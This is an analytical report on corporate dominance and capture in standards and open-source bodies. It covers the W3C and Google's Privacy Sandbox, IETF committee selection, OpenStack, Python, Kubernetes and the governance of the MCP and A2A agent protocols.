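In January 2023 the law firm Preiskel & Co accused large companies of "stacking the deck". The firm was acting for the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group whose members can stay anonymous, and had earlier told the W3C that one company had over 100 times as many attendees as most others. Apple and Google supplied 26 of the 132 participants in the W3C's privacy group, and their employees had edited a W3C questionnaire on privacy and security. The questionnaire treats third-party sites as riskier, which the firm said favoured companies with large audiences of their own. The W3C rejected formal objections to the questionnaire from 51Degrees, a company run by James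 Rosewell, one of the campaign's founders.

These facts show concentration and a motive, but not that participants' positions mattered more than their arguments. Third-party cookies do let companies track people across sites, and an engineer with no stake in the matter could have written a similar questionnaire. The complainants also had a commercial interest in keeping the cookies.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Google's "Privacy Sandbox" browser changes in January 2021. It worried that Google would restrict rivals' tracking while keeping its own, favour its own advertising services through Chrome, and deny users a real choice about their data (CMA, 2025). It thought that, without outside scrutiny, the plans would probably be an abuse of a dominant position. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult other companies,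 not to discriminate against rivals, and to let the regulator oversee the work. Preiskel & Co wrote that the CMA had identified "key infringements of the law", but the CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records that the case ended without a decision on whether Google had broken the law.

Google then gave up the plan in stages. In July 2024 it said it would let users choose whether to keep third-party cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped the new prompt that would have offered that choice. The CMA proposed to release Google from its commitments. All 15 organisations that responded objected, and some feared that Google would change its mind again. The CMA released Google on 17 October 2025, reasoning that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies.

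On the same day, Google retired most of the Privacy Sandbox tools, citing "low levels of adoption", according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* (2025). Fewer than 20 per cent of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions, and in tests summarised by the CMA, websites earned materially less from advertising with the new tools than with cookies. In November, Google's engineers scheduled the tools for removal in version 150 of Chrome, according to Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies* (2025). Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* says that lessons from one of the tools will inform a W3C standard for measuring whether advertisements work.

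Rosewell called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. Google did lose, and a loss is stronger evidence about capture than a win. But it lost because a regulator supervised the plan and too few websites and advertisers wanted the tools, not because of the W3C.

Google also didn't need the W3C's approval to change Chrome, so there was no W3C decision for it to capture. The W3C defended itself on this ground in 2020, telling complainants that it had no power over private companies' products. The campaigners' more plausible worry was that discussion at the W3C made one company's plan look like a shared standard. The result isn't clearly good for users either, since third-party cookies still work in ordinary Chrome browsing.

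### Exclusion that nobody planned

Some people end up outside a standards body even though no company has tried to keep them out. Corinne Cath used 65 interviews and two years of fieldwork to study how this happens at the IETF. *The technology we choose to create*, an article from that research, describes people who tried to get the IETF to consider human rights when it designs protocols. Many participants believed that a protocol doesn't dictate how people will use it. Someone who believes this can easily treat an advocate's concerns as irrelevant to the engineering, without any ill will.

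In slides for a meeting of network operators, Cath (2021) blamed a confusion between "procedural openness" and "cultural accessibility". The IETF's procedures let anyone join a mailing list, but newcomers also have to cope with how people behave there. An essay on Hackcurio, a website about hacker culture, discusses a video in which a speaker tells IETF participants that passion is fine but that they should think about where they direct it. The essay raises the questions of whether the IETF's culture is inclusive enough and what its participants would be willing to change.

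*Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* (Cath, 2026) goes further, arguing that cultural practices undermine the IETF's commitment to openness and that power there doesn't operate through formal exclusion. Suppose a newcomer asks a question and gets a curt reply that refers to an argument from ten years ago. The newcomer may well give up, with nothing to appeal because nobody broke a rule, and the archive will show only that someone posted once and left.

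Large companies can gain from this by doing no more than paying someone to stay until they learn how the group works. Niels ten Oever, in a paper published by the Ford Foundation, also blames the lack of central authority, arguing that it gives dominant companies disproportionate power because bodies that run on consensus are essentially places where an industry regulates itself. On this account, nobody has the job of speaking for people who aren't there.

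Fieldwork is good at showing how people get discouraged, but it can't measure how many leave for that reason or whether the documents would have been different if they had stayed. Cath's article also focuses on human rights advocates, who were asking the IETF to take on an unfamiliar kind of question. Engineers with a better way to route traffic may have an easier time. Still, anyone who looks for capture only in companies giving orders would miss this kind of exclusion.

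### The case for company involvement

Companies in a standards body are often competitors, and each has a reason to stop the others from taking it over. For example, about 200 companies took part in OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, and many were direct rivals, according to *Cooperation among competitors in the open-source arena* (2016). HP, Canonical and Rackspace all sold public cloud services based on OpenStack. If one of them had changed the shared code to favour its own products, the others would have had a reason to object and the engineers to back up their objections.

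Competitors have also co-written thousands of IETF drafts, and a standard that rivals write together is more likely to work in all their products. Huawei's large staff at the IETF gave its drafts no measurable advantage in adoption.

Companies also do a great deal of work that volunteers couldn't. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, found that companies supplied about 80 per cent of the developers and 90 per cent of the changes in an average release. In the release that the researchers examined in detail, companies also did most of the dull work, including 93 per cent of the bug fixing and 92 per cent of the reorganising of old code. Projects with a wider mix of companies also had more volunteers.

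This is a strong argument against treating a high company share as a problem in itself, but it is weaker when the companies want the same thing. Google, Microsoft and Apple compete over browsers, but all three supported copy-protected video, so their rivalry didn't help viewers who wanted to save a film. The EFF objected on viewers' behalf but didn't make a browser.

### What happened when companies left OpenStack

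Hundreds of companies took part in OpenStack, but *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022) found that more than 73 per cent of the code repositories were each dominated by a single company. It also found that dominated projects were less likely to survive.

One reason may be that dominance discourages others from taking part. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 34 OpenStack developers, and 18 thought that having a dominant company was associated with fewer other companies being involved. One wrote that smaller participants worry about being "free labor" for the main sponsor. In the project records, projects that depended more on one company did have fewer other companies and volunteers.

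A project dominated by one company is also at risk if that company loses interest. Rackspace started quark, a project to provide networking for large numbers of machines, and it became inactive after Rackspace withdrew. More than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in a given release later left. A developer at one of them said it left because its attempt to build a public cloud had failed. The number of companies contributing to OpenStack fell from 222 in the 14th release to 86 in the 24th.

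Dominance may not have caused all of these failures. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* identifies five patterns of dominance. In one of them, "last remaining", a company dominates because the others have already left, so the project's decline produced the dominance. Some single-company projects were narrow from the start. Linbit, which sells storage software, was the only contributor to a tool for connecting its own product to OpenStack, and few other companies would have had a reason to contribute.

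None of this is evidence that a company steered OpenStack against its purpose. The harm came when the company stopped taking part, as it did for Python when Microsoft stopped supporting the work to make it faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a community should check on any project in which one company makes more than half of the changes, and recruit other companies if the project is important. This check would warn early of dependence on one company, but it wouldn't have detected the problem with EME, where several companies wanted the same result.

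## Which rules have limited dominant participants?

Standards bodies mostly write their safeguards to stop a company from taking over, although OpenStack suffered mainly when companies left. They usually limit how many people from one company can sit on a committee. These limits are easy to check, and at least one changed a committee's membership in 2026. Rules that affect who writes or builds the standards are much harder to find.

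### How the IETF draws its selectors

The IETF chooses its leaders through a Nominating Committee, or NomCom, rather than by election. Each year the committee fills about half the seats on the IESG and the IAB. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, RFC 8713) sets out the rules. The president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, appoints a chair, who asks for volunteers and picks ten at random as the voting members. Sitting members of the IESG and the IAB can't volunteer. The committee proposes one candidate for each post. The IAB must confirm candidates for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm candidates for the IAB.

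In July 2026 the chair of the IETF's nominating committee drew its voting members by feeding the winning numbers from four lotteries into a published formula, so the result was unpredictable and anyone could check it afterwards. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026), the committee is filling seven posts on the IESG, six on the IAB and one at the IETF Trust, which manages the IETF's intellectual property.

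A random draw gives every volunteer the same chance, which is different from giving every company the same chance. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 people, of whom 30 gave Huawei as their employer and 20 gave Cisco. If the draw had no other rule, the chance that Huawei would get exactly *k* of the ten seats would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{162}{10-k}}{\binom{192}{10}}$$

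The numerator counts the committees with *k* people from Huawei and 10 − *k* from elsewhere, and the denominator counts all possible committees.

| Seats for Huawei | Random draw only (%) | At most two per company (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 5.2 | 0 |

A company with a single volunteer would have about a 5 per cent chance of a seat, while Huawei would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one. The last column shows the effect of RFC 8713's limit of two voting members with the same primary affiliation. The chair works down the randomly ordered list and skips anyone whose company already has two seats. The figures leave out the small effect of seats that open up when another company reaches the limit. Huawei's expected number of seats falls from about 1.6 to 1.3, so the limit prevents it from winning three or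 more seats but leaves most of its advantage in place.

The 2026 draw produced one of those extreme results. According to IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026), four of the first ten names drawn from a pool of 168 came from Huawei. The chair seated two of them, skipped a fifth Huawei volunteer further down the list, and gave the other two seats to engineers from Nokia and Zscaler. Several of the five had listed different Huawei companies as their affiliations, including an Irish subsidiary, but the chair treated these companies as one.

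The year before, Huawei got only one seat, while AKAYLA, a firm with just two volunteers, got two, judging by the members listed in IETF's *Nominating Committee 2025/2026*. The odds against AKAYLA getting two were about 400 to 1, but random selection can sometimes give a tiny company as many seats as Huawei can ever have.

### Ways round the limit

The limit of two is still in force. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) changed the rules on who can volunteer but kept the limit. *Gender Representation in the IETF Nominating Committees* (Knodel and Tarakiyee, 2026) proposes adding reserved seats so that the voting members aren't all of one gender, and would also keep the limit.

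Duke calculated how many volunteers an attacker would need to take over the committee. With 300 honest volunteers and no limit, one company would need 365 volunteers for an even chance of getting six of the ten seats. With the limit, it would need two allies, and the three companies would need 771 volunteers between them. Recent pools have had fewer than 200 people, so an attacker would need fewer volunteers than Duke calculated, but still more than everyone else combined. Six seats might not be enough, because the committee's chair sets the voting rule. Duke thinks seven members acting together could almost certainly get their way, but three companies can't get seven seats under the limit.

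It would be cheaper for a company to disguise its connection to volunteers, either by paying people at other organisations to support its agenda or by having its own volunteers give false affiliations. The IETF doesn't routinely check what volunteers write, although it publishes the list so that others can. RFC 8713 also leaves "affiliation" undefined and relies on participants to report it honestly. Three people on the 2025 list worked for Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, and a chair would have to decide whether they counted as affiliated with Huawei. A member who changes jobs keeps the seat, even if the new employer then has three members.

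Duke's own changes made it cheaper to create eligible volunteers. Someone can now qualify by logging in to one session at each of three online meetings out of the last five, instead of traveling to three meetings. People who recently served as a working group chair or secretary, or who wrote two RFCs in five years, also qualify. Easier entry also brings in more honest volunteers, which makes an attack harder. But all of these routes are easiest for people whose employers pay them to take part.

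The limit also applies only to the people who choose the leaders. RFC 8713 doesn't cap the number of IESG members from one company, and many candidates need an employer's support to take the job.

### A recall procedure that nobody has finished

Participants can petition to remove a leader before the end of a term. The petition needs signatures from 20 people qualified to serve on the Nominating Committee, with no more than two from the same affiliation, so the signers must represent at least ten affiliations. The Internet Society's president then appoints a chair, who draws a recall committee in the same way as a Nominating Committee. The committee can remove the leader only with three-quarters of the votes.

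An IETF draft written under the previous version of these rules reported that nobody had ever carried out a recall, though at least one petition had got fairly far. On an IETF mailing list, one participant remembered that a petition once needed only one signature, and that nobody had attempted a recall then either. The participant thought that the IETF might never have needed a recall, or that the procedure might be too hard to start. The record doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the threat of a recall can influence behavior even if nobody carries one out.

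Moonesamy and Klensin's *Revision of the Recall Initiation Model* proposed requiring fewer signatures for a recall petition and letting remote participants sign. The draft expired, but Duke's rules have since achieved part of the proposal, because people who qualify for the Nominating Committee by attending online can now also sign.

### Employer caps and elections

Python applies its cap directly to its leaders, allowing no more than two of the five steering council members to work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-ranked of the three drops out and the sixth-placed candidate moves up. If a job change puts a third colleague on the council, someone has to resign, which is stricter than the IETF's rule. Smith and Stufft (2018) proposed the system in *The Steering Council Model*. They took most of the details from Django, a Python web framework,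 and said they wanted the system to be boring.

The cap doesn't seem to have changed the result of any election, and the published results of the first election record no conflict of interest. Python's 2022 council did reach the limit, with Gregory P. Smith and Thomas Wouters both working at Google. The stated aim was to avoid the appearance that one company dominates, which a cap can do without disqualifying anyone. The cap may also affect who chooses to stand, but the results can't show that.

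Python has a quicker removal procedure than the IETF. Any member of the core team can call a vote of no confidence in one council member or the whole council, and the vote goes ahead if another member seconds it within a week. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes cast. The IETF requires 20 signatures to start the process because thousands of people take part and one angry participant could tie it up. That risk is lower in Python, where people need the support of two-thirds of the core team to join it.

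Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, has a steering committee of seven. Active contributors elect its members for two-year terms (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). The election rules allow at most two seats per employer and count companies under common ownership as one, which deals with the Futurewei problem. A company with many contributors can still use their votes to help decide which outsiders win the other five seats.

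### Seats that companies pay for

Kubernetes belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a fund within the Linux Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compare the CNCF's rules with those of similar foundations. Its member companies pay for different levels of membership. Platinum members, who pay the most, each appoint one person to the governing board. Gold members get one seat for every five members and silver members one for every ten, up to three seats for each group. Gold members therefore gain no more seats after the fifteenth member and silver members none after the thirtieth, while every new platinum member adds a seat. Developers on CNCF projects elect two more board members, and the chairs of two technical bodies also sit on the board.

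Money has a less direct effect on the CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee. The governing board elects six of its eleven members, companies that use the software elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the existing members choose the last two. The board can therefore fill a majority of seats without anyone else's support. The CNCF also has a separate advisory body for companies that use the technology but don't sell it. The W3C had no similar body for people who watch films during its dispute over copy protection. However, the users represented at the CNCF are organisations that pay to join.

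The CNCF's charter lists neutrality among its values and promises to avoid "pay-to-play" decisions. Critics can quote the promise when they object to a decision. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a company can nearly always say that its own project is better, and someone would have to show that the decision depended on the payment.

PyTorch, a tool for building AI models that began at Facebook (now Meta), has a lead maintainer with the final say, much like Torvalds or van Rossum. A large majority of its core maintainers can remove the lead, a power that Bucknall and colleagues found missing from MCP's rules. How much this protects outsiders depends on who the core maintainers are, because those who share the lead's employer may hesitate to use this power. The last change of leadership didn't test it, because the longtime lead, Soumith Chintala, stepped down when he left Meta in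 November 2025.

### When the threat of a fork works

People who can't vote a leader out can still leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaints work better when leaders believe the people complaining might leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to be heard. When the EFF resigned from the W3C, the copy-protection standard stayed as it was and the W3C had one fewer member arguing against it.

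Leaving an open-source project is unusually powerful because people who leave can take a copy of the code. The best-known case is Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. The company Joyent owned the name and managed the project, and by late 2014 contributors were frustrated by its control and the wait for a new major release. In December some of the most active contributors started a fork called io.js. An open technical committee made its decisions, and no more than a third of the members could work for the same employer.

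Io.js, a fork of Node.js, had its first release in January 2015 and frequent releases after that. In February Joyent announced plans for an independent Node.js Foundation. The two projects merged their code in Node.js 4.0 that September, under a technical committee of the new foundation. Joyent had already set up an advisory board before the fork, so it might have given up some control anyway. But after the fork Joyent could no longer take its time, because the people doing much of the work could do it on io.js instead.

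A fork is less of a threat when a project has strong network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. Suppose a company would gain $g$ a year from a fork with better rules. Another $N$ users are on the project, the company gets a benefit $b$ from being compatible with each of them, and a fraction $f$ would follow it to the fork. If the fork is incompatible with the original, it pays only if

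$$g > b(1-f)N$$

Suppose a company would gain 50,000 dollars by forking a project, gets 10 dollars of benefit from each other user it stays compatible with, and expects a fifth of those users to follow it. If the project has 1,000 other users, the company would lose 8,000 dollars in compatibility benefits by forking, so it should fork. If there are 100,000, it would lose 800,000 dollars and should stay, even if the project is badly run. The leaders of a large project can work this out too, so they have less reason to listen to the company. In practice, the company would also have to pay to maintain its fork.

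People can still leave a large network if most of them move together or the fork remains compatible. Io.js could run most existing Node.js packages, so developers gave up little by trying it. The browser makers who set up the WHATWG likewise kept HTML compatible with existing pages, and they brought their own users with them. Ethereum Classic kept few of Ethereum's users, as expected for an incompatible version backed by a small group.

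### Who writes and who builds

None of the limits on committee seats stops one company from writing most of a standard's text. The leading employers' share of RFC authors was rising while the IETF was already drawing its Nominating Committee at random. The draw wasn't meant to prevent this, and it affects authorship only indirectly. The committee picks Area Directors, who pick working group chairs, who judge whether a group wants to adopt a draft.

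A cap on authorship would probably do more harm than good. A company at its limit could pay a consultant to submit its next proposal, or it could stop doing dull maintenance work, most of which is done by companies in OpenStack. A better option would be to leave authors' names out of the announcements of new drafts, as the IETF's staff once did by accident. Readers could still look up the names, but they would be more likely to open a newcomer's draft.

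Members of Python's steering council must abstain when they have a conflict of interest, and a proposal then needs a majority of the remaining members. Under this rule, a council member from Meta would arguably have had to abstain from the vote on removing the global interpreter lock, because Meta had offered engineers to help with the work. Python's rules don't define a conflict, though, so the rule depends largely on members recognising their own.

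Rules have little control over whether companies build a standard, because none of the bodies can order a company to build anything. The W3C's and the WHATWG's rules on implementations make it harder for one browser maker to write its own product into a standard, but they give browser makers as a group more power over everyone else. Users can sometimes refuse a change, as Ethereum's did with ProgPoW, but a small company with a good proposal and few users has to rely on others choosing to build it.

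## Who sets the rules for AI agents in 2026?

The IETF spent decades working out its limits on dominant participants. The organisations that set standards for AI agents have had about two years, and their rules give more authority to fewer people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, employs both of the people who make the final decisions on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used protocol for agents. Eight companies have guaranteed seats at the foundation that hosts MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A), the main protocol for passing work between agents, has a committee of eight companies, only three of which also have guaranteed seats at the MCP foundation.

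### One order, two protocols

For a language model to find out how many tomatoes a restaurant has in stock, the software around the model has to send a request to the inventory system. Before MCP, developers often wrote a separate connection for each pair of assistant and tool, so ten assistants and 100 tools could need 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol like MCP, each assistant and each tool has to support the protocol only once, which takes 110 implementations.

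Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, describe a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. With some invented details, the exchange might go like this:

1. The restaurant's agent connects to an MCP server, a small program that sits in front of the inventory system. The server sends back a list of its tools and describes the input and output of each one.
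2. The model picks the tool that checks stock and fills in "tomatoes". The server runs the check and returns 4 kilograms.
3. The agent fetches a supplier's Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that describes what the supplier's agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires.
4. The restaurant's agent sends an A2A message asking for 40 kilograms of plum tomatoes by Friday. The supplier's agent opens a task with its own identifier.
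5. The supplier has run out of plum tomatoes, so its agent pauses the task and offers another variety. The restaurant's agent accepts, and the task ends with a quote.

The inventory tool does one thing and returns a result, while the supplier's agent decides how to fill the order. That agent may use its own MCP tools, but the restaurant's agent sees only the messages and the progress of the task. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can then structure the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can supply proof that someone authorised the payment.

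Small choices in these documents affect who has to do what. MCP's specification requires users' consent before an assistant accesses their data, but leaves assistant makers to ask for it. A2A standardises the Agent Card but not the directory in which agents look for one. A company that ran the most popular directory could therefore influence which suppliers other companies' agents find.

### From company projects to a shared foundation

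Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which accompanied the fifth version of the specification, reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits.

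Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, which announced the project on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025). IBM had released a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol, a month before A2A, and merged it into A2A that August. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) names seven founding organisations of the A2A project. IBM isn't among them, but it now has a seat on the project's committee. The seat looks like the kind of concession that Simcoe's model of standards committees predicts, in which the winning side gives the losing side something in order to reach agreement sooner.

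The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026. Huawei uses the protocol to connect its phone assistant to apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants the same way.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a fund within the Linux Foundation with its own members and board. It began on 9 December 2025 with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)). Anthropic donated MCP. Block, a payments company, donated goose, a program that runs agents. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for the instructions software projects leave for agents. Three more projects joined in 2026, including A2A in August. The AAIF grew from fewer than 40 members at its launch to more than 250 by the time A2A joined, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

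### What eight companies control at the AAIF

Most members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) are companies that pay for one of three levels of membership. The fees below come from its price list for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Fee (US dollars) | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
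| Gold | 200,000 | One seat shared by all | None |
| Silver | 5,000 to 75,000, by number of employees | None | None |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have been the same since the launch. The charter allows no more than eight, so the price list marks the level as unavailable, and a ninth company can't buy a permanent seat. Bucknall and colleagues found no such cap at the two other Linux Foundation funds they examined.

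Platinum members hold eight of the board's nine seats. AWS's David Nalley chairs the board, and Shopify holds the one gold seat, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. That seat represents all the gold members, including 18 announced in February (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)) and Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo, which joined in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). At list prices, those 21 companies pay a total of $4.2 million, while the eight platinum members pay $2.8 million. Under the formula used by the fund that hosts Kubernetes, the 21 gold members would have three seats.

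The board controls the budget and has a say over which projects join. The technical committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews their proposals. Anthropic chairs this committee and Microsoft co-chairs it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's list of members. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch the meetings or the recordings (Agentic AI Foundation). Gold and silver members can propose and chair working groups on subjects such as security and agents that buy things. They can do much of the work this way, but they have no vote on the technical committee.

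Neither body writes the text of MCP or A2A, because each project has its own rules for that. A company that wants a new field in an MCP message gains little from a seat on the AAIF's board. The board matters more to a company that wants to bring a competing protocol into the foundation or change who sits on the board.

### Did contributing A2A give Google a veto?

Bucknall and colleagues describe an unusual provision in the AAIF's charter. During a three-year "startup period", platinum members that have contributed projects can veto amendments to the charter, new rules and policies, any increase in the cap on platinum membership, and the admission of new projects. If the period began when the AAIF did, it runs until December 2028.

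Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each have this veto. Google, also a platinum member, created A2A but arguably did not gain a veto when the protocol moved to the AAIF in August 2026, because Google had nothing left to contribute. It had given A2A to the Linux Foundation more than a year earlier, and a committee of eight companies was running the protocol. Axios describes the move as a transfer from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio to the AAIF.

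Bucknall and colleagues, writing in October, list A2A among the AAIF's projects but name only Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as able to use the veto. That suggests Google doesn't have one, though they don't discuss the question, and the answer depends on how the AAIF interprets "contributed". If Google does qualify, a fourth company could block any attempt to open up the board before the end of 2028. If it doesn't, Google has the same formal power as Bloomberg, which has contributed no project.

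Each of the three companies could have used its veto to keep A2A out, and none did. This is only mild evidence that they aren't using the foundation to shut out rivals, because A2A mostly does a different job from MCP. An application from a protocol that competed directly with MCP would be a better test.

### Who decides what goes into MCP

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a document modelled partly on Python's PEPs. The author posts it on GitHub and finds a sponsor, and the proposal then goes through discussion and a trial implementation (Model Context Protocol). The core maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, and two lead maintainers can veto any decision.

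The Model Context Protocol project's core group has eight members, including the lead maintainers. The project's governance page names them, and its announcements, including the *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026), give employers for most of them.

| Person | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core | Anthropic |
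| Clare Liguori | Core | AWS |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Google |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core | Microsoft |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Paul Carleton | Core | One of the eight platinum members |

Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone who leads MCP works for a platinum member of the AAIF, which is the basis for the last entry. Anthropic employs at least three of the eight people, and four if Carleton also works there. This count understates Anthropic's influence, because the two leads appoint and remove the other six and can act alone where core maintainers need several approvals.

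The leads of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) serve for life. Its rules on roles reserve the position for "project founders" and offer no way to work up to it. When a lead leaves, the remaining lead picks a successor. Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented MCP with Soria Parra, has left the role, and in 2026 Soria Parra announced that Delimarsky would join him as lead. Delimarsky had led the November 2025 release and helped write the protocol's authorisation rules, but he wasn't one of its inventors (Model Context Protocol). He came to Anthropic from Microsoft.

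Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to these rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote, after at least five days for comments. The leads belong to the core group, so they presumably vote too. In that case an amendment needs six of the eight votes, and Anthropic can't pass one without support from other companies. Linux Foundation staff must also approve it, through the legal entity that holds the project. On paper, the other core maintainers can therefore stop the leads from rewriting the rules, but the leads could replace any who refused to support a change.

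Soria Parra (2025) wrote in *Model Context Protocol Governance* that the hierarchy only described how the project already made decisions and could change later. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected electing new leads as slow and potentially disruptive, and thought that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the rules unstable. He filed the succession proposal on 5 December 2025, four days before the AAIF's launch, and argued that it was better to settle the succession while the leadership was stable.

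MCP cites Python as a model, but its rules still give one or two unelected people the kind of authority that Guido van Rossum gave up in 2018.

The main argument for keeping the core small is coherence. When many companies change a protocol at once, it can easily end up with several ways of doing the same thing. The project's rules leave most decisions to working groups and the maintainers of particular parts, so that the core can concentrate on the overall design. A small group can also act quickly. In March 2025 MCP added a way for applications to register with servers they had never dealt with before. Many developers implemented it badly, and one study found a flaw in 96.6 per cent of the real servers it tested. The November 2025 release, eight months later, moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback. By comparison, a typical RFC published in 2020 had taken more than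 three years from its first draft.

### Do individual seats prevent capture?

MCP's rules give positions to individuals, not companies. Soria Parra's reasons were that decision-makers should put the protocol ahead of corporate interests, no organisation should be able to capture the project, and the project should keep its people when they change jobs.

The rule partly protects maintainers from their employers. AWS can't replace Liguori with someone more obedient, and she would keep her position if she left for another company. But the rule doesn't limit how many positions one company's employees can hold. Python also gives council seats to individuals, and it still needed a cap of two per employer. MCP's rules would allow the leads to fill the whole core with colleagues.

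Two announcements in 2026 named four new members of the core group. Three work for Microsoft, Google and AWS, and only the fourth, Alexander, works for Anthropic.

To become a member, the first formal step up, a newcomer needs sponsors from two different organisations, which the project describes as a guard against capture. But a single core or lead maintainer can sponsor a newcomer instead, which weakens the guard. The rule for disputes inside working groups is stronger, because the core maintainer who settles them can't share an employer with the people involved.

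### The case against MCP's rules

Bucknall and colleagues compared MCP and the AAIF with the IETF in October 2026. They argue that many small design choices have together given a few technology companies authority over agent protocols. They accept that the IETF has its own problems with openness. But IETF participants can petition to recall a leader, whereas nobody outside the leadership of MCP or the AAIF can remove one.

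They are also concerned that the same people hold several positions. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and the committee's co-chair is a core maintainer of MCP. Cooper is a core maintainer and sits on both the committee and the board. If a competitor to MCP applied to join the AAIF, this committee would review it, and Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy that would require the chair to step aside.

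They worry that the leads could use this authority to favour their employer's products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or refuse a security measure that would cost their employer money. They don't claim that anyone has abused that authority.

A dispute in April 2026 comes closest to a real example. When an MCP server runs on the user's computer, the assistant starts it by passing a command from a settings file to the operating system. The company OX Security pointed out that anyone who could alter that file could run any program. One proposed fix was for assistants to launch only servers with a verified description. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings file is trustworthy, and that assistant makers should add their own safeguards.

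Anthropic had a neutral reason to refuse the fix, which would have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developer did more work. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of capture. It does show that authority still lay with Anthropic, which gave the answer four months after donating the protocol to a neutral foundation.

Bucknall and colleagues see a possible conflict between their two main worries, weak security and concentrated authority. A small group with the power to insist on a secure design may do better than a large one that has to agree first. They borrow a distinction from political science between rules that people had a say in, rules made through an open and accountable process, and rules that serve people well. They judge MCP mainly on the first two and leave open whether it serves its users well. Its discussions and code are public, which counts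 in its favour, but outsiders have little power to hold its leaders to account.

Anyone who dislikes the rules can fork MCP under its licence. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork would work in practice, because the companies most able to back a rival already support MCP through the AAIF.

### A2A's company seats

A2A's founders took the opposite approach to membership and gave each of the eight seats on its technical steering committee to a company: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. A company can replace its representative at any time, according to a March 2026 copy of the Agent2Agent project's governance rules.

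No company has more than one vote, and no one has a veto. The committee aims for consensus but can decide by a majority of those at a meeting, provided at least half the members attend. If only four companies attended, three could decide for all eight. An electronic vote requires five of the eight.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have so much influence over MCP, have no seat on this committee. Most of the members sell business software or cloud services, and their customers want agents from different suppliers to work together. The Agentic AI Foundation counts 1,289 contributors to A2A from 262 organisations, so about 3 per cent of contributing organisations have a vote.

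The arrangement was meant to be temporary. Under the rules, the committee must choose a permanent way of filling its seats, such as elections. The new method is to take effect 18 months after the project began, unless the committee picks another date. Counting from the June 2025 announcement, the default date would be late December 2026.

Only Google, Microsoft and AWS have a place in all three groups. Each has a seat on the AAIF's board and technical committee, an employee among MCP's core maintainers and a vote on A2A. They also run the cloud services where many companies host their agents. If the three agreed on something, they could do a lot to bring it about, but they would still need Anthropic's consent to change MCP.

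### Work at the IETF and the W3C

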